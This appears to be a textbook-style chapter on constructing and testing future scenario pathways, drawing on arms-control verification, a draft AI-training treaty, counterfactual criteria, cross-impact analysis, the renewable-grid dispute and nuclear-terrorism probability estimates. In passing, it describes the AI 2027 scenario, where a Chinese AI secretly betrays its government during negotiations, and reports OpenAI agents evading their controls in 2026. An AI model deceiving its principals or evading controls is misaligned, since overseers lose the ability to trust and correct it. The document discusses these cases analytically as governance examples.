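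Bowie's argument can be written in symbols, though he used none. Suppose a government gains G from cheating if nobody notices and loses L if somebody does, and let p be the probability that somebody notices. The government gains on average from cheating only if (1 − p)G > pL, or p < G/(G + L). If the gain and the loss are equal, a 50 per cent chance of detection is enough to remove the advantage of cheating, but if the gain is nine times the loss, the chance has to be 90 per cent.

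The chance of detection also depends on how long the cheating takes. Suppose inspectors have a 10 per cent chance of noticing a secret project in any month, independently of other months. Their chance of finding it is 19 per cent within two months and 72 per cent within a year (1 − 0.9¹²). Bowie therefore wanted limits on things that a country could secretly rebuild only on a large scale or over a long time. He accepted that inspectors would probably never find hidden nuclear material, but a government would also need missiles or aircraft to use it, and these are harder to hide.

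His reply is weakest for total disarmament, which was Kahn's main target. Ten hidden bombs make little difference if everyone else has a thousand, but they could be decisive if everyone else has none. Bowie recognised this. A stricter treaty can therefore need much better inspection. Bernard Feld, a physicist who also wrote for *Daedalus*, reported that most people regarded weapons hidden before inspections began as the main technical obstacle to drastic disarmament.

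Bowie also had an answer to Kahn's point about ambiguous evidence. He thought it might be better to let each government judge the evidence for itself than to make inspectors prove a violation to an international court, which many people assumed would be necessary. A government that suspected a violation could openly take counter-measures and offer to reverse them if the suspected country proved its innocence. An innocent country can usually do that more easily than inspectors can prove guilt, and the counter-measures give it a reason to try. However, a government looking for an excuse to leave the treaty could take counter-measures on thin evidence, a risk Bowie doesn't dwell on.

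### Two imagined AI agreements

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, includes a deal between the United States and China. The deal comes in one of the story's two endings, where the leading American company slows down to make its systems safer. By mid-2028 each country has an AI system far more capable than any human, and these systems help negotiate the deal. The two countries then gradually replace their old chips with new ones that reveal tampering and run only AI systems that comply with the treaty. Once they have finished, neither country can secretly run a system that breaks the treaty.

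Unlike the treaty in the running example, this deal comes after the governments have built the most powerful systems, so it does not show that they would limit training beforehand. Both governments want to avoid a war, and both rely on AI advisers that tell them a deal is possible. The chips make most inspections unnecessary, but somebody still has to check the design and the factories. An objector can fairly ask how Chinese officials could check work done by machines that they don't understand. The scenario gives grounds for this worry, because the Chinese system has its own goals and secretly betrays its government in the negotiations, leaving China's leaders with false confidence in the treaty.

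Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, come closer to the running example. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that regards advanced AI as likely to cause human extinction, and they have written out a draft treaty article by article. They measure training in floating-point operations, the basic sums that a chip performs, and propose these limits:

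- Nobody may train a system with more than 10²⁴ operations.
- Training that uses between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations needs approval and monitoring.
- Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, has to be in a monitored facility.
- Governments ban research that would lead towards superintelligence or make the treaty impossible to verify.

The first limit is strict. The paper estimates that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, had already used about four times that amount.

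The third limit exists to enforce the first. According to the draft, an H100 can perform 989 trillion operations a second. Sixteen of them would need two years to perform 10²⁴ operations at full speed, or four years at a more realistic half speed. Someone who stayed just under the limit on unmonitored chips would therefore need years to break the limit on training.

A secret data centre with 10,000 of these chips, working at half speed, could perform 10²⁴ operations in a little over two days, less than the five days the draft gives an accused government to explain itself. By Bowie's standard this may not matter much, because a system trained with 10²⁴ operations would be weaker than many that already exist. To perform a hundred times as many, the same data centre would need nearly eight months. Hidden chips, unlike hidden warheads, are useful only while they are running, and throughout those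 months the data centre would draw at least seven megawatts of electricity and give off as much heat. Scher and colleagues expect satellites to spot sites of that size.

Other parts of the problem look more like Kahn's hidden bombs. Each year, researchers have been finding ways to reach a given level of ability with about a third as many operations as the year before. If that continued from 2034, when the treaty in the AI example enters into force, to the accusation in 2037, a cheat would need only one twenty-seventh of the computation. The draft therefore restricts research as well as chips. But a few researchers with ordinary computers could work on a new method in secret. Scher and colleagues concede that inspectors might miss them and propose interviews, protection for whistleblowers, and tracking where AI specialists work. Feld suggested a similar census of scientists in 1960, but noted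 that it would miss students who went directly from university into secret laboratories.

The draft depends heavily on what leaders believe. Scher and colleagues say neither government was worried enough in 2025 to accept it, but think leaders who understood the danger would act. Leaders' beliefs also affect how good the inspection has to be. A leader who thinks superintelligence would kill everyone gains nothing by building it secretly, so even a small chance of detection would deter him. But if he thinks it would let his country dominate the world, G is enormous to him, and hardly any inspection system could deter him. The most difficult case is two leaders who each accept the danger but suspect the other doesn't.

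Scher and colleagues answer some of the objections to the draft treaty. They accept that monitoring chips and researchers could help an authoritarian government, but think that an unrestricted race would concentrate power even more. A country that broke the treaty could quickly start training again, because the chips would still exist. The draft requires a country that withdraws to give a year's notice and to hand over or disable its large groups of chips, but a country set on racing ahead might do neither. Scher and colleagues chose this risk over destroying all the chips so that people could keep using current AI systems. The limits would also stop working if somebody found a way to build powerful AI with far fewer chips.

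Kahn's case against a nuclear freeze suggests another objection. He argued that a freeze would block improvements that made weapons safer, citing missiles, which were less vulnerable and less prone to accidents than the bombers they replaced. A ban on AI research might similarly prevent somebody from finding a safer way to build AI. MIRI would reply that nobody can yet tell which new methods are safe. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, also admit that a halt would be difficult to implement, would delay the benefits of AI, and would not be a complete strategy.

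Scher and colleagues collect precedents for nearly every article of their draft. They note that a precedent shows that governments can agree to a measure of that kind, but not that the measure would work for AI. This is enough to rebut the claim that no government would ever admit foreign inspectors to its most sensitive sites, since the United States and the Soviet Union both did so under the INF Treaty.

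### Steps 3 to 5 again

The temporary halt in step 3 lasts six months. A short halt limits what a side can gain by cheating, but the gain may still be large. In 2025, Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. An American president who kept to the halt while China cheated might lose his country's entire lead. Monitoring power use at a list of known sites would not reassure him, so the halt also has to let each side visit a few unlisted sites of its choice.

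The two governments are more likely to manage this if they have prepared for it. Barnett and Scher propose building an "off switch" before anyone has decided to use it. By this they mean the technical, legal and institutional means to stop AI development. Governments that disagree about the danger could still agree to build one. Scher and colleagues also sketch a staged route to their treaty, which they call a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation. It starts with joint declarations and research on verification. The two governments then set up secure channels, notify each other of large training runs, and test inspection methods before they accept any limits. The channel the two governments announced in September 2026 would come early in this route.

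In step 4, the builder should include signature and ratification as separate events and give the Senate a reason to approve. The treaty also needs enforcement. It could borrow an idea from the Montreal Protocol and let only members buy the most advanced chips. China might value that access, although an American critic would say it gives away the advantage that export controls are meant to protect.

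Step 5 exposes a problem in the MIRI draft. Inspecting a suspected site requires the consent of every member of the Executive Council, and at first the only members are the United States and China. If the United States accuses China, China can veto the inspection. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which the draft models these inspections, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote to stop it. Even so, no country requested one in the convention's first 25 years. The American government could still use its own satellites and spies. The draft also allows it to sabotage or bomb the site as a last resort, normally after trying measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. But sanctions can take years to work, and China has a veto in the Security Council.

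Bowie's counter-measures could put pressure on Beijing sooner. With them, the last part of the pathway might read:

"The two governments sign the treaty in 2033, and it enters into force in 2034. Either may suspend its own limits, one site at a time, if the other refuses an inspection. In 2037 American satellites show new power lines running to an aluminium works in western China. Beijing says the pictures are fake and refuses to let anyone in. Washington announces that it will restart one of its closed training centres in sixty days, and will shut it again if inspectors can visit the works. Beijing admits them on the fiftieth day. They find 3,000 unregistered chips belonging to a local company, and Beijing hands the chips over."

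This gives Beijing a reason to open the site, because refusing would let the Americans start training again while China stayed under suspicion. It also lets Beijing blame somebody else for the violation. An objector could reply that fifty days is long enough to move the chips that mattered, or that Beijing would respond to the American threat by restarting a centre of its own. The builder can answer the first objection by letting both sides watch the roads out of a suspected site as soon as either makes an accusation. The second is harder to answer, because a Chinese leader who wanted to leave the treaty could use the American threat as an excuse.

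## Checking that the steps can all happen together

In the AI example, a company in a third country causes the payments failure, but the treaty that follows binds only the United States and China. Each step is believable on its own, but an objector could point out that the treaty would not have stopped the company that caused the disaster. The builder therefore has to check the finished steps against one another.

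### Cotenability in arguments about the past

Steps are cotenable if they can all happen in the same world. The philosopher Nelson Goodman introduced the word in the 1940s in his work on counterfactuals, which are statements about what would have happened if something had been different. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist, and Aaron Belkin, a political scientist, later made cotenability one of six criteria for judging counterfactuals in *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (1996). *Squeezing Water out of Stones. On Historical Counterfactuals* (University of Turku, 2020) goes through the six one by one. The criteria concern the past, but a scenario builder can adapt them.

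| Criterion | For a claim about the past | For a future pathway |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Specify what changes and what follows from it | Specify what happens in each step and which later step needs it |
| Cotenability | The reasons linking the change to its result must fit with one another and with the change | The reasons given for one step must still hold when the other steps happen |
| Historical consistency | Alter as few well-established facts as possible | Start from the present as it is, and depart from it only where the end state requires |
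| Theoretical consistency | Use links that fit well-established theories | Name the theory behind each link |
| Statistical consistency | Use links that fit well-established statistics | Check how often similar events have had the result the step needs |
| Projectability | Draw testable predictions from the links and compare them with other cases | Do the same, and say what people should observe before the end state arrives |

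The usual example of a failure of cotenability is an argument by the economic historian Robert Fogel. He claimed that the American economy would have grown only slightly more slowly in the nineteenth century without railways, partly because Americans would have invented the internal combustion engine sooner. The philosopher Jon Elster replied that a country able to build cars fifty years early would also have been able to build railways. Fogel's reason therefore conflicted with the absence of railways he was asking readers to imagine. Tetlock and Belkin pointed out that Elster had not shown Fogel's conclusion was wrong, since the economy might have managed without railways for other reasons.

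The University of Turku commentary argues that cotenability is too strict a criterion. Suppose a colony of bacteria doubles every hour and has reached 4,000. A biologist can sensibly say that if there had been 8,000, there would have been 16,000 an hour later, even though the growth rate rules out 8,000 at that moment. The objection is fair when someone only wants to know what would follow from a change, because they can simply suppose the change. But someone building a scenario argument has to reach every step from the present, and can't suppose a step that the rest of the pathway rules out. Cotenability therefore matters more for a future pathway than for many questions about the past.

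The criteria about theory and statistics are harder to meet. Lebow (2000), in *What's So Different About a Counterfactual?*, argues that history and international relations have no generally accepted theories to be consistent with. He asks only that writers state which theories and findings they rely on, so readers can judge them. He also points out that accidents, illnesses and undelivered messages fall outside any theory of politics, although they are often the most believable way to change the course of events. The payments failure in the AI example is such an event, so the builder can't derive it from a theory but can name the theory behind the governments' reactions to it.

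### Going through the pathway in order

The builder can start at the first step and check, each time, whether the actors could still take the next one. Lebow gives an example in which they could not. Suppose Richard Nixon had narrowly won the 1960 election. He was more hawkish than John F. Kennedy, so it seems reasonable that he would have bombed the Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962 rather than blockading the island. But for the same reason, he would probably also have sent American forces to save the failing Bay of Pigs invasion in April 1961. If they had overthrown Castro, there would have been no communist Cuba for the missiles. A builder who gives an actor a motive should check whether the actor would have acted on it earlier.

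A step may also need conditions that the builder hasn't mentioned. Some historians have argued that prompt public health measures could have saved many lives during the Black Death. Lebow replies that people in fourteenth-century towns would have had to believe that human action could affect the spread of disease, and the towns would have needed the power to restrict travel and trade over merchants' objections. Neither condition was realistic at the time.

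The narrow membership of the AI treaty is a similar gap. The rule that only members may buy the most advanced chips could help fill it by giving the third country a reason to join. But that country must still decide whether to join, so the pathway needs another step.

The dates have to allow for changes of leader as well as the length of the negotiations. American presidents can win only two elections, so one who first wins in 2028 must leave office by January 2037. Xi Jinping would turn 84 that year. The leaders who live through the payments failure in 2029 may therefore be out of office when the accusation of cheating comes in 2037. If the treaty's survival depends on those two leaders remembering the failure, the fifth step would then fail. The builder should give both governments reasons to keep the treaty that their successors would share, such as not wanting to lose their view into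 the other's data centres.

People who build a pathway often forget that other actors will respond to each step. Lebow criticises the historian Niall Ferguson for this. Ferguson suggested that Germany might have averted the First World War by adding 300,000 men to its army in 1913, because a stronger Germany would have felt safer. Lebow replies that if France and Russia had each expanded their armies by half as much, the German general staff would have been no better off than before. He adds that a stronger Germany might just as well have been more confident of winning and keener to fight.

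In the AI example, the companies that own the data centres would respond first. During the halt, an American or Chinese company might rent computing power in a country outside the agreement. The builder could have both governments forbid this, but each would then have to check what its own companies were doing abroad.

A pathway may also rely on the same convenient failure several times. In many disaster stories, the guards miss the warning signs at every stage. Failures can repeat, as when OpenAI's agents evaded its controls in July 2026 and again in September. But people usually try to fix a failure once they notice it, so the builder has to explain why the fix didn't work or why nobody attempted one.

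Convenient successes deserve the same suspicion. Three steps of the AI example require each government to accept evidence that it cannot fully check for itself: the banks' records, the readings of power use during the halt, and the inspectors' findings at the aluminium works. One success may make the next easier, because officials learn to trust a method that has worked. But a single exposed forgery could discredit all three kinds of evidence.

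### Historical precedents

The last check is whether anything comparable has happened at the speed and scale the pathway requires. Jessica Jewell and Aleh Cherp, who study energy transitions, have used this check to judge climate pathways. Models can produce a path on which the world stops burning coal in time to meet a temperature target, but most of these models don't represent parliaments, unions or mining towns. In *On the political feasibility of climate change mitigation pathways* (2020), Jewell and Cherp judge feasibility by whether particular actors have the capacity to bear the burden of a change in a given place and time. They look for past cases in which similar actors made a similar change.

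*Historical precedents and feasibility of rapid coal and gas decline required for the 1.5°C target* (2021), by Vadim Vinichenko and his coauthors, compares declines in climate scenarios with episodes since 1960 in which countries cut their use of a fossil fuel for electricity. In about half of the scenarios that keep warming to 1.5 degrees, coal use in Asia falls faster than in any comparable case. Many of the other declines have precedents only where governments replaced oil with coal, gas or nuclear power because they feared for their energy supplies. Someone who cites those cases should therefore explain what would make governments equally afraid of relying on coal.

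A step without precedent can still be possible, since every precedent was once the first of its kind. But the builder has to identify what would make this case different. The choice of comparison also matters. The INF Treaty is a precedent for letting foreign inspectors into secret sites, but those inspectors watched two governments destroy missiles they had agreed to give up. An AI treaty would limit machines that companies were still buying and using for profit.

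### Cross-impact balance analysis

Five steps make ten pairs to compare, and twenty steps make 190, which is too many for most people to keep in mind. Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle published a systematic method, cross-impact balance analysis, in 2006. ZIRIUS, his institute at the University of Stuttgart, describes it in *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis Lab* as suited to subjects that people understand only qualitatively and that are too complex to work through in their heads.

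The analyst chooses the factors that matter and lists the states each can take. Cascade Institute's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis (CIB)* describes the next step, which is to score how far each state promotes or inhibits the states of every other factor, using published research, expert interviews or the analyst's own estimates. A common scale runs from −3 (strongly inhibits) to +3 (strongly promotes). To test a combination of states, one for each factor, the analyst adds up the scores that each possible state receives from the chosen states of the other factors. The combination is self-consistent if no factor has another state with a higher total than the one chosen.

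Here is a small version for the AI example, with three factors of two states each. The two governments blame the payments failure on each other or on a shared fault, their rivalry is intense or moderate, and they refuse or accept inspections. The scores are invented for illustration. Each score shows how strongly the state on the left promotes the more cooperative state at the top, and the less cooperative state gets the same score with the opposite sign.

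| State | Blame a shared fault | Moderate rivalry | Accept inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blame each other | – | −2 | −2 |
| Blame a shared fault | – | +1 | +2 |
| Intense rivalry | −2 | – | −1 |
| Moderate rivalry | +1 | – | +1 |
| Refuse inspections | 0 | −1 | – |
| Accept inspections | 0 | +2 | – |

There are eight combinations. In one, the governments blame each other, the rivalry is intense and they refuse inspections. The totals are −2 for blaming a shared fault, −2 − 1 = −3 for moderate rivalry and −2 − 1 = −3 for accepting inspections. All three totals are negative, which favours mutual blame, intense rivalry and refusal, so this combination is self-consistent. The fully cooperative combination is also self-consistent, with totals of +1, +3 and +3. The other six are not. For example, if the governments blame each other and the rivalry is intense but they accept inspections, the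 total for accepting is −3, which favours refusal.

The pathway has to get from the hostile combination to the cooperative one. Suppose the investigators convince both governments that the fault is shared, while the rivalry stays intense. The total for accepting inspections is then +2 − 1 = +1, so the governments accept. Their acceptance raises the total for moderate rivalry to +1 + 2 = +3, and a calmer relationship makes it easier to keep blaming the shared fault. But until the rivalry eases, it pushes both governments back toward blaming each other, with a score of −2. In the running example, this lasts from the investigators' finding in 2030 until at least 2034, when the treaty enters into force. The builder should therefore add something that protects the finding, such as publishing the records so that outside laboratories can reproduce the fault.

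Changing one number can block this path. If intense rivalry contributes −3 instead of −1 to the total for inspections, the total becomes +2 − 3 = −1, and the governments refuse inspections even though they agree about the fault. The fully cooperative combination is still self-consistent, but the governments can no longer reach it this way. The analyst therefore has to check the order of events as well as the consistency of the end state.

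Schweizer and Kriegler (2012), in *Improving environmental change research with systematic techniques for qualitative scenarios*, applied the method to the widely used scenarios in the IPCC's *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* (2000), which follow four main storylines about how the world might develop. They found that the four varied widely in internal consistency. They also used the method to build and rank a very large number of other combinations, and found that the report's experienced writers had underrepresented a more consistent type of storyline, in which development is highly carbon-intensive. These results depend on scores supplied by experts, however, so if the experts share a mistaken belief about how economies work, the results will reflect it.

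### The dispute over all-renewable energy

Utilities and grid operators have often argued that large amounts of wind and solar power would make power systems fail, because the supply varies with the weather. Jacobson, Delucchi and colleagues (2015) tried to rebut this for the United States in *Low-cost solution to the grid reliability problem*. Jacobson, a Stanford engineer, told Stanford News (2015) that sceptics had never studied a wholly renewable system that served every purpose and combined cheap storage with flexible demand.

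Jacobson and colleagues used a computer model to match energy supply and demand across the 48 contiguous states every thirty seconds from 2050 to 2055. In the model, homes, transport and industry all ran on electricity or on hydrogen made with it. Nearly all the energy came from wind, sunlight and water, with no gas, biofuels or nuclear power. The system stored surplus power in several forms, including hydrogen and heat in underground soil. When supply fell short, some users waited up to eight hours, then the system drew on stored electricity, and finally on hydropower. The researchers reported no blackouts in the main run or in 19 further simulations, at a cost of about 11 cents per kilowatt-hour.

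The simulation tests whether the finished system would work, so it is closer to a snapshot than a pathway. Someone building a full pathway would also have to explain who would install the roughly 490,000 large wind turbines, and when.

In 2017, Clack, Qvist and 19 colleagues published a critique, *Evaluation of a proposal for reliable low-cost grid power*, in the same journal. They granted that an energy system without fossil fuels, nuclear power or bioenergy was theoretically possible given unlimited resources, but denied that the 2015 paper had shown it to be feasible at low cost.

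Their best-known objection was about hydropower. The 2015 paper's supporting information implied that American dams could never produce more than about 145 gigawatts at once, but one of its graphs showed them producing 1,300 gigawatts. At that rate, the dams would generate more electricity in an hour than they produced on an average day in the plan. The two figures cannot both be true of the same dams, so the paper's own assumptions were not cotenable. This contradiction mattered because the plan relied on hydropower as the last resort whenever everything else ran short.

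Clack and colleagues alleged a similar contradiction over flexible demand, which reached 1,944 gigawatts in one graph although a table seemed to limit it to 1,064. This objection is weaker. Dividing the simulation's total energy demand by its number of hours gives the table's overall figure, so the table must contain averages, and demand can exceed its average for a few hours. But the critics also argued that factories would need much larger equipment to use so much power in short bursts, and that point still holds.

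They also compared the plan with existing facilities and past rates of construction. It needed 514.6 terawatt-hours of underground heat storage, while the largest such facility held 0.0041 terawatt-hours. The United States would have had to install generating capacity at more than fourteen times its average rate over the previous 55 years, and more than six times its fastest rate. The model treated all supply and demand as if they were in one place, so it could not show whether power lines could carry the electricity or whether the grid would stay stable after a fault.

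Jacobson replied the day the critique appeared. In EcoWatch's *4 Reasons Nuclear and Fossil Fuel Supporters Criticizing 100% Renewable Energy Plan Are Wrong*, he accused the critics of spreading false information and said that most had worked in or advocated for nuclear power, fossil fuels or carbon capture. The critics had declared no conflict of interest, and their backgrounds don't affect whether dams limited to 145 gigawatts can supply 1,300. Jacobson also sued Clack and the journal's publisher that year but dropped the case in 2018.

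The defence on hydropower was more useful. An article on EcoWatch said the model had assumed extra turbines at existing dams, so that they could release water faster without using more over the year. The article called the paper's failure to mention this an omission in the writing, not an error in the model. Stanford University's *Studies on Grid Reliability With High Penetrations of Wind, Water, and Sunlight*, a list of Jacobson's research, now has a "Clarification" beside the 2015 paper.

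Adding turbines reconciles the two figures, but the builder then has to defend a new assumption. Clack and colleagues had already objected that the extra turbines would probably require major reconstruction of the dams, including new tunnels and pipes, and that the paper included none of the cost. Releasing the water faster also doesn't answer their objection to the annual total. The plan needed about 402 terawatt-hours of hydropower a year, 13 per cent more than American dams had produced in their best year of the previous 25.

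The EcoWatch article also proposed another route, in which batteries or larger solar thermal plants would cover the shortages so that the dams would not need to release water so fast. If that works, the hydropower objection defeats the 2015 pathway but does not show that no pathway exists. The new route would still need its own cost estimates and simulations, and it would not make the old paper's figures correct. According to UC San Diego's *Fighting Global Warming and Climate Change Requires a Broad Energy Portfolio*, the critics thought that a much greater role for renewable energy might be feasible with experience, and they did not claim that every route would fail.

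Later research has produced many more routes. A 2022 review by Christian Breyer and 22 colleagues, *On the History and Future of 100% Renewable Energy Systems Research*, reported that most studies of fully renewable systems had found them feasible at low cost. Jacobson was a co-author, and many of the others had written such studies. In 2025 Jacobson and his colleagues published another comparison, of 149 countries, which again favoured wind, water and solar power over carbon capture. Other researchers still think that excluding nuclear power and carbon capture is costly. Nestor Sepulveda and colleagues (2018) found that including low-carbon sources that run in any weather cut the cost of carbon-free electricity by 10 to 62 per cent.

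Some of the precedents have changed as well. China installed about 277 gigawatts of solar power in 2024, more than twice what the world installed in 2017, when the critique appeared. Jacobson and colleagues left out stationary batteries in 2015 because they cost too much, but by 2025 California alone had more than 15 gigawatts of them. The critics' worry about the grid remains. In April 2025 Spain and Portugal lost power when voltage rose out of control, and a Spanish government inquiry blamed inadequate voltage control. Wind and solar plants can help control voltage if they have the right equipment, so the blackout doesn't rule out a renewable grid. But a simulation that only balances supply and demand would not have predicted the blackout.

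By 2026 no large industrial country ran all its transport, heating and industry on wind, water and sunlight. Clack and colleagues disagreed with Jacobson about whether the United States could build such a system by the 2050s at low cost. Few researchers in this dispute claim that the system is physically impossible, and Clack and colleagues never did. Simulating the finished system cannot settle their disagreement with Jacobson without a believable account of how it would be built.

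## Estimating how likely the path is

If all the steps of a pathway can happen together, it is wrong to say the outcome could never happen, but it may still be too unlikely to plan for. People understand how lightning could kill a commuter tomorrow, yet few change their route to work because of it.

Whether an outcome is worth planning for depends on its probability, its stakes and the cost of planning. An official who gives the AI treaty a 1 per cent chance might still pay two lawyers to draft a temporary halt, because a draft is cheap and would be valuable if the opportunity arose. To decide, he needs at least a rough probability, and a pathway gives him a starting point for estimating it.

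### Multiplying along a path and adding across routes

The conditional probability of a step is its probability given that all the earlier steps have happened. To estimate the probability of a whole path, the builder multiplies the conditional probabilities of its steps. If P(B | A) means the probability of B given A, the rule is:

P(S₁ ∧ S₂ ∧ … ∧ Sₙ) = P(S₁) × P(S₂ | S₁) × … × P(Sₙ | S₁ ∧ … ∧ Sₙ₋₁)

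The steps of a pathway are seldom independent, meaning that one step usually changes the probability of another. Multiplying the probability that each step has on its own, as people often do, therefore seldom works. For example, a reciprocal halt in AI training is very unlikely in an ordinary year, but the probability needed for step 3 is that of a halt after both governments have traced a disaster to a fault that their own newest systems may share.

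The table gives two sets of probabilities for the AI example. All of them are invented.

| Step, given the ones before it | Little preparation | More preparation |
|---|---|---|
| 1. An AI system does serious damage in both countries | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 2. Both governments conclude that they share the danger | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 3. They agree a temporary reciprocal halt | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 4. A treaty with inspections enters into force | 0.3 | 0.6 |
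| 5. The treaty survives its first alleged violation | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Whole path | about 0.013 | about 0.076 |

With little preparation, the path has about a 1.3 per cent chance of happening, even though every step has at least a 30 per cent chance. An objector therefore cannot name an impossible step, but would very probably be right to predict that the whole path won't happen.

Now suppose that the governments practise exchanging records before the disaster, draft the halt in advance, test inspection methods during the halt, and write a rule for suspending limits if one side refuses an inspection. Step 1 stays at 0.6, because none of this stops a company from releasing a faulty model. No other figure more than doubles, but the chance of the whole path rises almost sixfold, to 7.6 per cent, because modest improvements at several steps compound. Modest errors in the estimates compound in the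 same way. Nobody has evidence good enough to tell 0.3 from 0.5 at step 2, so an honest builder would report a range, perhaps 1 to 8 per cent, rather than a precise figure.

The same figures show how the estimate should change as events unfold. If there has been little preparation, the disaster would raise the chance of reaching the end state only from 1.3 to 2.2 per cent, because a disaster was already fairly likely. Agreement that the danger is shared would then raise it to 7.2 per cent, the halt to 18 per cent, and the treaty's entry into force to 60 per cent.

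These probabilities belong to the steps as the table words them. A four-day payments failure in 2029, caused by a model from a third country, is only one way for step 1 to happen, and its chance is far below 0.6. A builder who used the probability of that exact event would get the probability of one particular story, which is tiny even for stories that come true. The estimate for a step should cover every version of it that leads to the next one. (Readers tend to make the opposite mistake and find a detailed version more likely, as experiments have shown.)

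There may also be other routes to the same treaty. The two countries might agree to inspections after a military AI system nearly starts a war, or as part of a trade bargain, without any disaster. Suppose the war-scare route has a 2 per cent chance and the trade route 1.5 per cent. Adding these to the original 1.3 per cent gives about 4.8 per cent. The treaty is therefore more than three times as likely as the one path the builder described, so showing that this path is improbable does not show that the treaty is improbable.

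The builder can add the routes only if no future belongs to two of them. He could reserve the original route for treaties that follow AI damage in both countries, the war-scare route for treaties that follow a scare without such damage, and the trade route for treaties that follow neither. Otherwise he has to subtract the overlap:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

Ignoring the overlap between routes makes little difference when their probabilities are small. But adding the chances of three overlapping routes at 40 per cent each would give 120 per cent, which is impossible.

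### Mueller and Bunn on nuclear terrorism

After the attacks of September 2001, many American officials and scholars feared that terrorists would build a nuclear bomb. Graham Allison of Harvard judged in 2004 that a nuclear terrorist attack on America within a decade was more likely than not. Even writers who disagreed often called it "not impossible".

The political scientist John Mueller argued in *Atomic Obsession* (2010) that it may be possible to overcome each obstacle, but that the likelihood of overcoming a whole series of them "could quickly approach impossibility". He listed twenty barriers a terrorist group would have to overcome to cause a nuclear explosion, and assumed a 50% chance of overcoming each, which he considered absurdly generous. The chance of overcoming all twenty is then one in 1,048,576. If the chance at each barrier is one in three, the overall chance is about one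 in 3.5 billion. Mueller called such exercises tentative and perhaps merely illustrative, and told readers who distrust them to skip the calculation.

Four years earlier Matthew Bunn (2006), in *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism*, had reached a very different figure. Bunn, a Harvard researcher and former White House adviser, supposed that two groups in the world were capable enough to have some chance, and that each had a 30 per cent chance of making a serious attempt in any year. That gives 0.6 attempts a year. In his model, a group seeking a weapon or the material for one relies on theft by outsiders, theft with inside help, the black market or a government. Each attempt uses one of these, so the routes do not overlap. For each route he multiplied the chance that a group would choose it by the chance that it would work, and the four products add up to 0.20. He then supposed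 a 0.4 chance of ending up with a working weapon and a 0.7 chance of delivering and detonating it:

0.20 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.056

An attempt therefore succeeds 5.6 per cent of the time. At 0.6 attempts a year, the chance of an attack somewhere in the world is about 3.4 per cent a year and 29 per cent over ten years.

Bunn called this one plausible set of values and invited readers to substitute their own. If the chances of getting the material and of making it into a weapon are both halved, the ten-year figure falls to 8 per cent. A writer at Arms Control Wonk (2007), a blog on nuclear policy, found the calculation plausible but would have put the risk ten times lower, because the material is so hard to get.

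Michael Levi, whose analysis Mueller both praises and disputes, took a position between the two. He catalogued the difficulties and pointed out that terrorists must succeed at every stage, so the defence has to stop them only once. But he thought nuclear terrorism was a real possibility, and that a good defence could only improve the odds of stopping it. He preferred to discuss the obstacles without putting numbers on them, because the subject is so complex and poorly understood. His view is coherent, since a long list of obstacles shows that a task is hard without showing whether the chance of success is one in fifty or one in a million. But it gives little help to an official who has to decide how much to spend.

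Repeated attempts explain some of the gap between the two calculations, but not most of it. Mueller's one in a million is for a single concerted effort, while Bunn's 29 per cent is for a decade with about six attempts. Six attempts at one in a million each have a combined chance of only about six in a million. For a single attempt, Bunn's figure is still nearly 60,000 times Mueller's.

Much of the difference between Bunn's and Mueller's estimates comes from the choice of steps. Bunn's terrorist groups face three hurdles (getting the material, making a weapon and using it), while Mueller's face twenty. If the odds at each hurdle were even, the chance of success would be one in eight with three hurdles and about one in a million with twenty, although both lists describe the same project. Mueller says that he could have made his list longer, and that his fifth barrier could just as easily have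 been split into three. If each of those three parts had even odds, the split would divide his answer by four without making the terrorists' task any harder.

An analyst who divides a task into more steps has to give each step a higher probability to keep the same overall estimate. Twenty steps give Bunn's 5.6 per cent if each has about an 87 per cent chance of success. Mueller and Bunn therefore disagree about whether a group that has passed the earlier barriers typically has a 50 per cent or an 87 per cent chance of passing the next one. Neither figure is obviously unreasonable. Bunn's short list also has a weakness, because his single figure of 0.4 for making a weapon covers about eight of Mueller's barriers, and it's easy to overestimate or underestimate the chance of passing all eight.

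The steps also depend on one another. Many of the twenty barriers concern whether the people involved stay loyal or get noticed. A group that has kept its members loyal through five stages is probably good at it, so it is more likely than an average group to keep them loyal through the sixth.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that one group in ten is highly capable and has a 95 per cent chance at every barrier, while the others have a 45 per cent chance. A group picked at random then has an even chance at any one barrier, since 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.45 = 0.5. Multiplying twenty even chances gives one in a million, but the true chance of passing all twenty is:

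0.1 × 0.95²⁰ + 0.9 × 0.45²⁰ ≈ 0.036

That is 3.6 per cent, not far from Bunn's figure. The capable groups account for almost all the successes. A group that has passed five barriers is probably one of them, and it has an 86 per cent chance of passing the sixth.

The example shows that even odds at each barrier, judged separately, are compatible with almost any overall probability between one in a million and several per cent. It doesn't show that any terrorist organisation comes near 95 per cent. Mueller can reply that none does, and that his even odds were already meant for a group that had passed the earlier barriers. The record gives him some support, since even Bunn reports that terrorists do not appear to have instigated any of the confirmed thefts of nuclear material.

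There was no nuclear terrorist attack in the twenty years from Bunn's article to the end of 2026. If the risk had been 3.4 per cent a year, the chance of this would have been about 50 per cent, while on Mueller's figures it was almost certain. Someone who began by thinking the two estimates equally credible should now favour Mueller's by only about two to one. The lack of an attack is far stronger evidence against the estimate of the physicist Richard Garwin, who in 2007 put the chance of a nuclear explosion in an American or European city at 20 per cent a year. If he had been right, the chance of nineteen years without one would have been about 1.4 per cent.

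An official planning precautions has to decide whether the chance of an attack over ten years is nearer to one in a hundred or one in a hundred thousand. The disagreement between Bunn and his milder critics, over 8 or 29 per cent, matters less. Bunn put the cost of an attack at $4 trillion, so even a 1 per cent chance means an expected loss of $40 billion. At six in a million, the expected loss is about $24 million, and most of the case for expensive precautions disappears.

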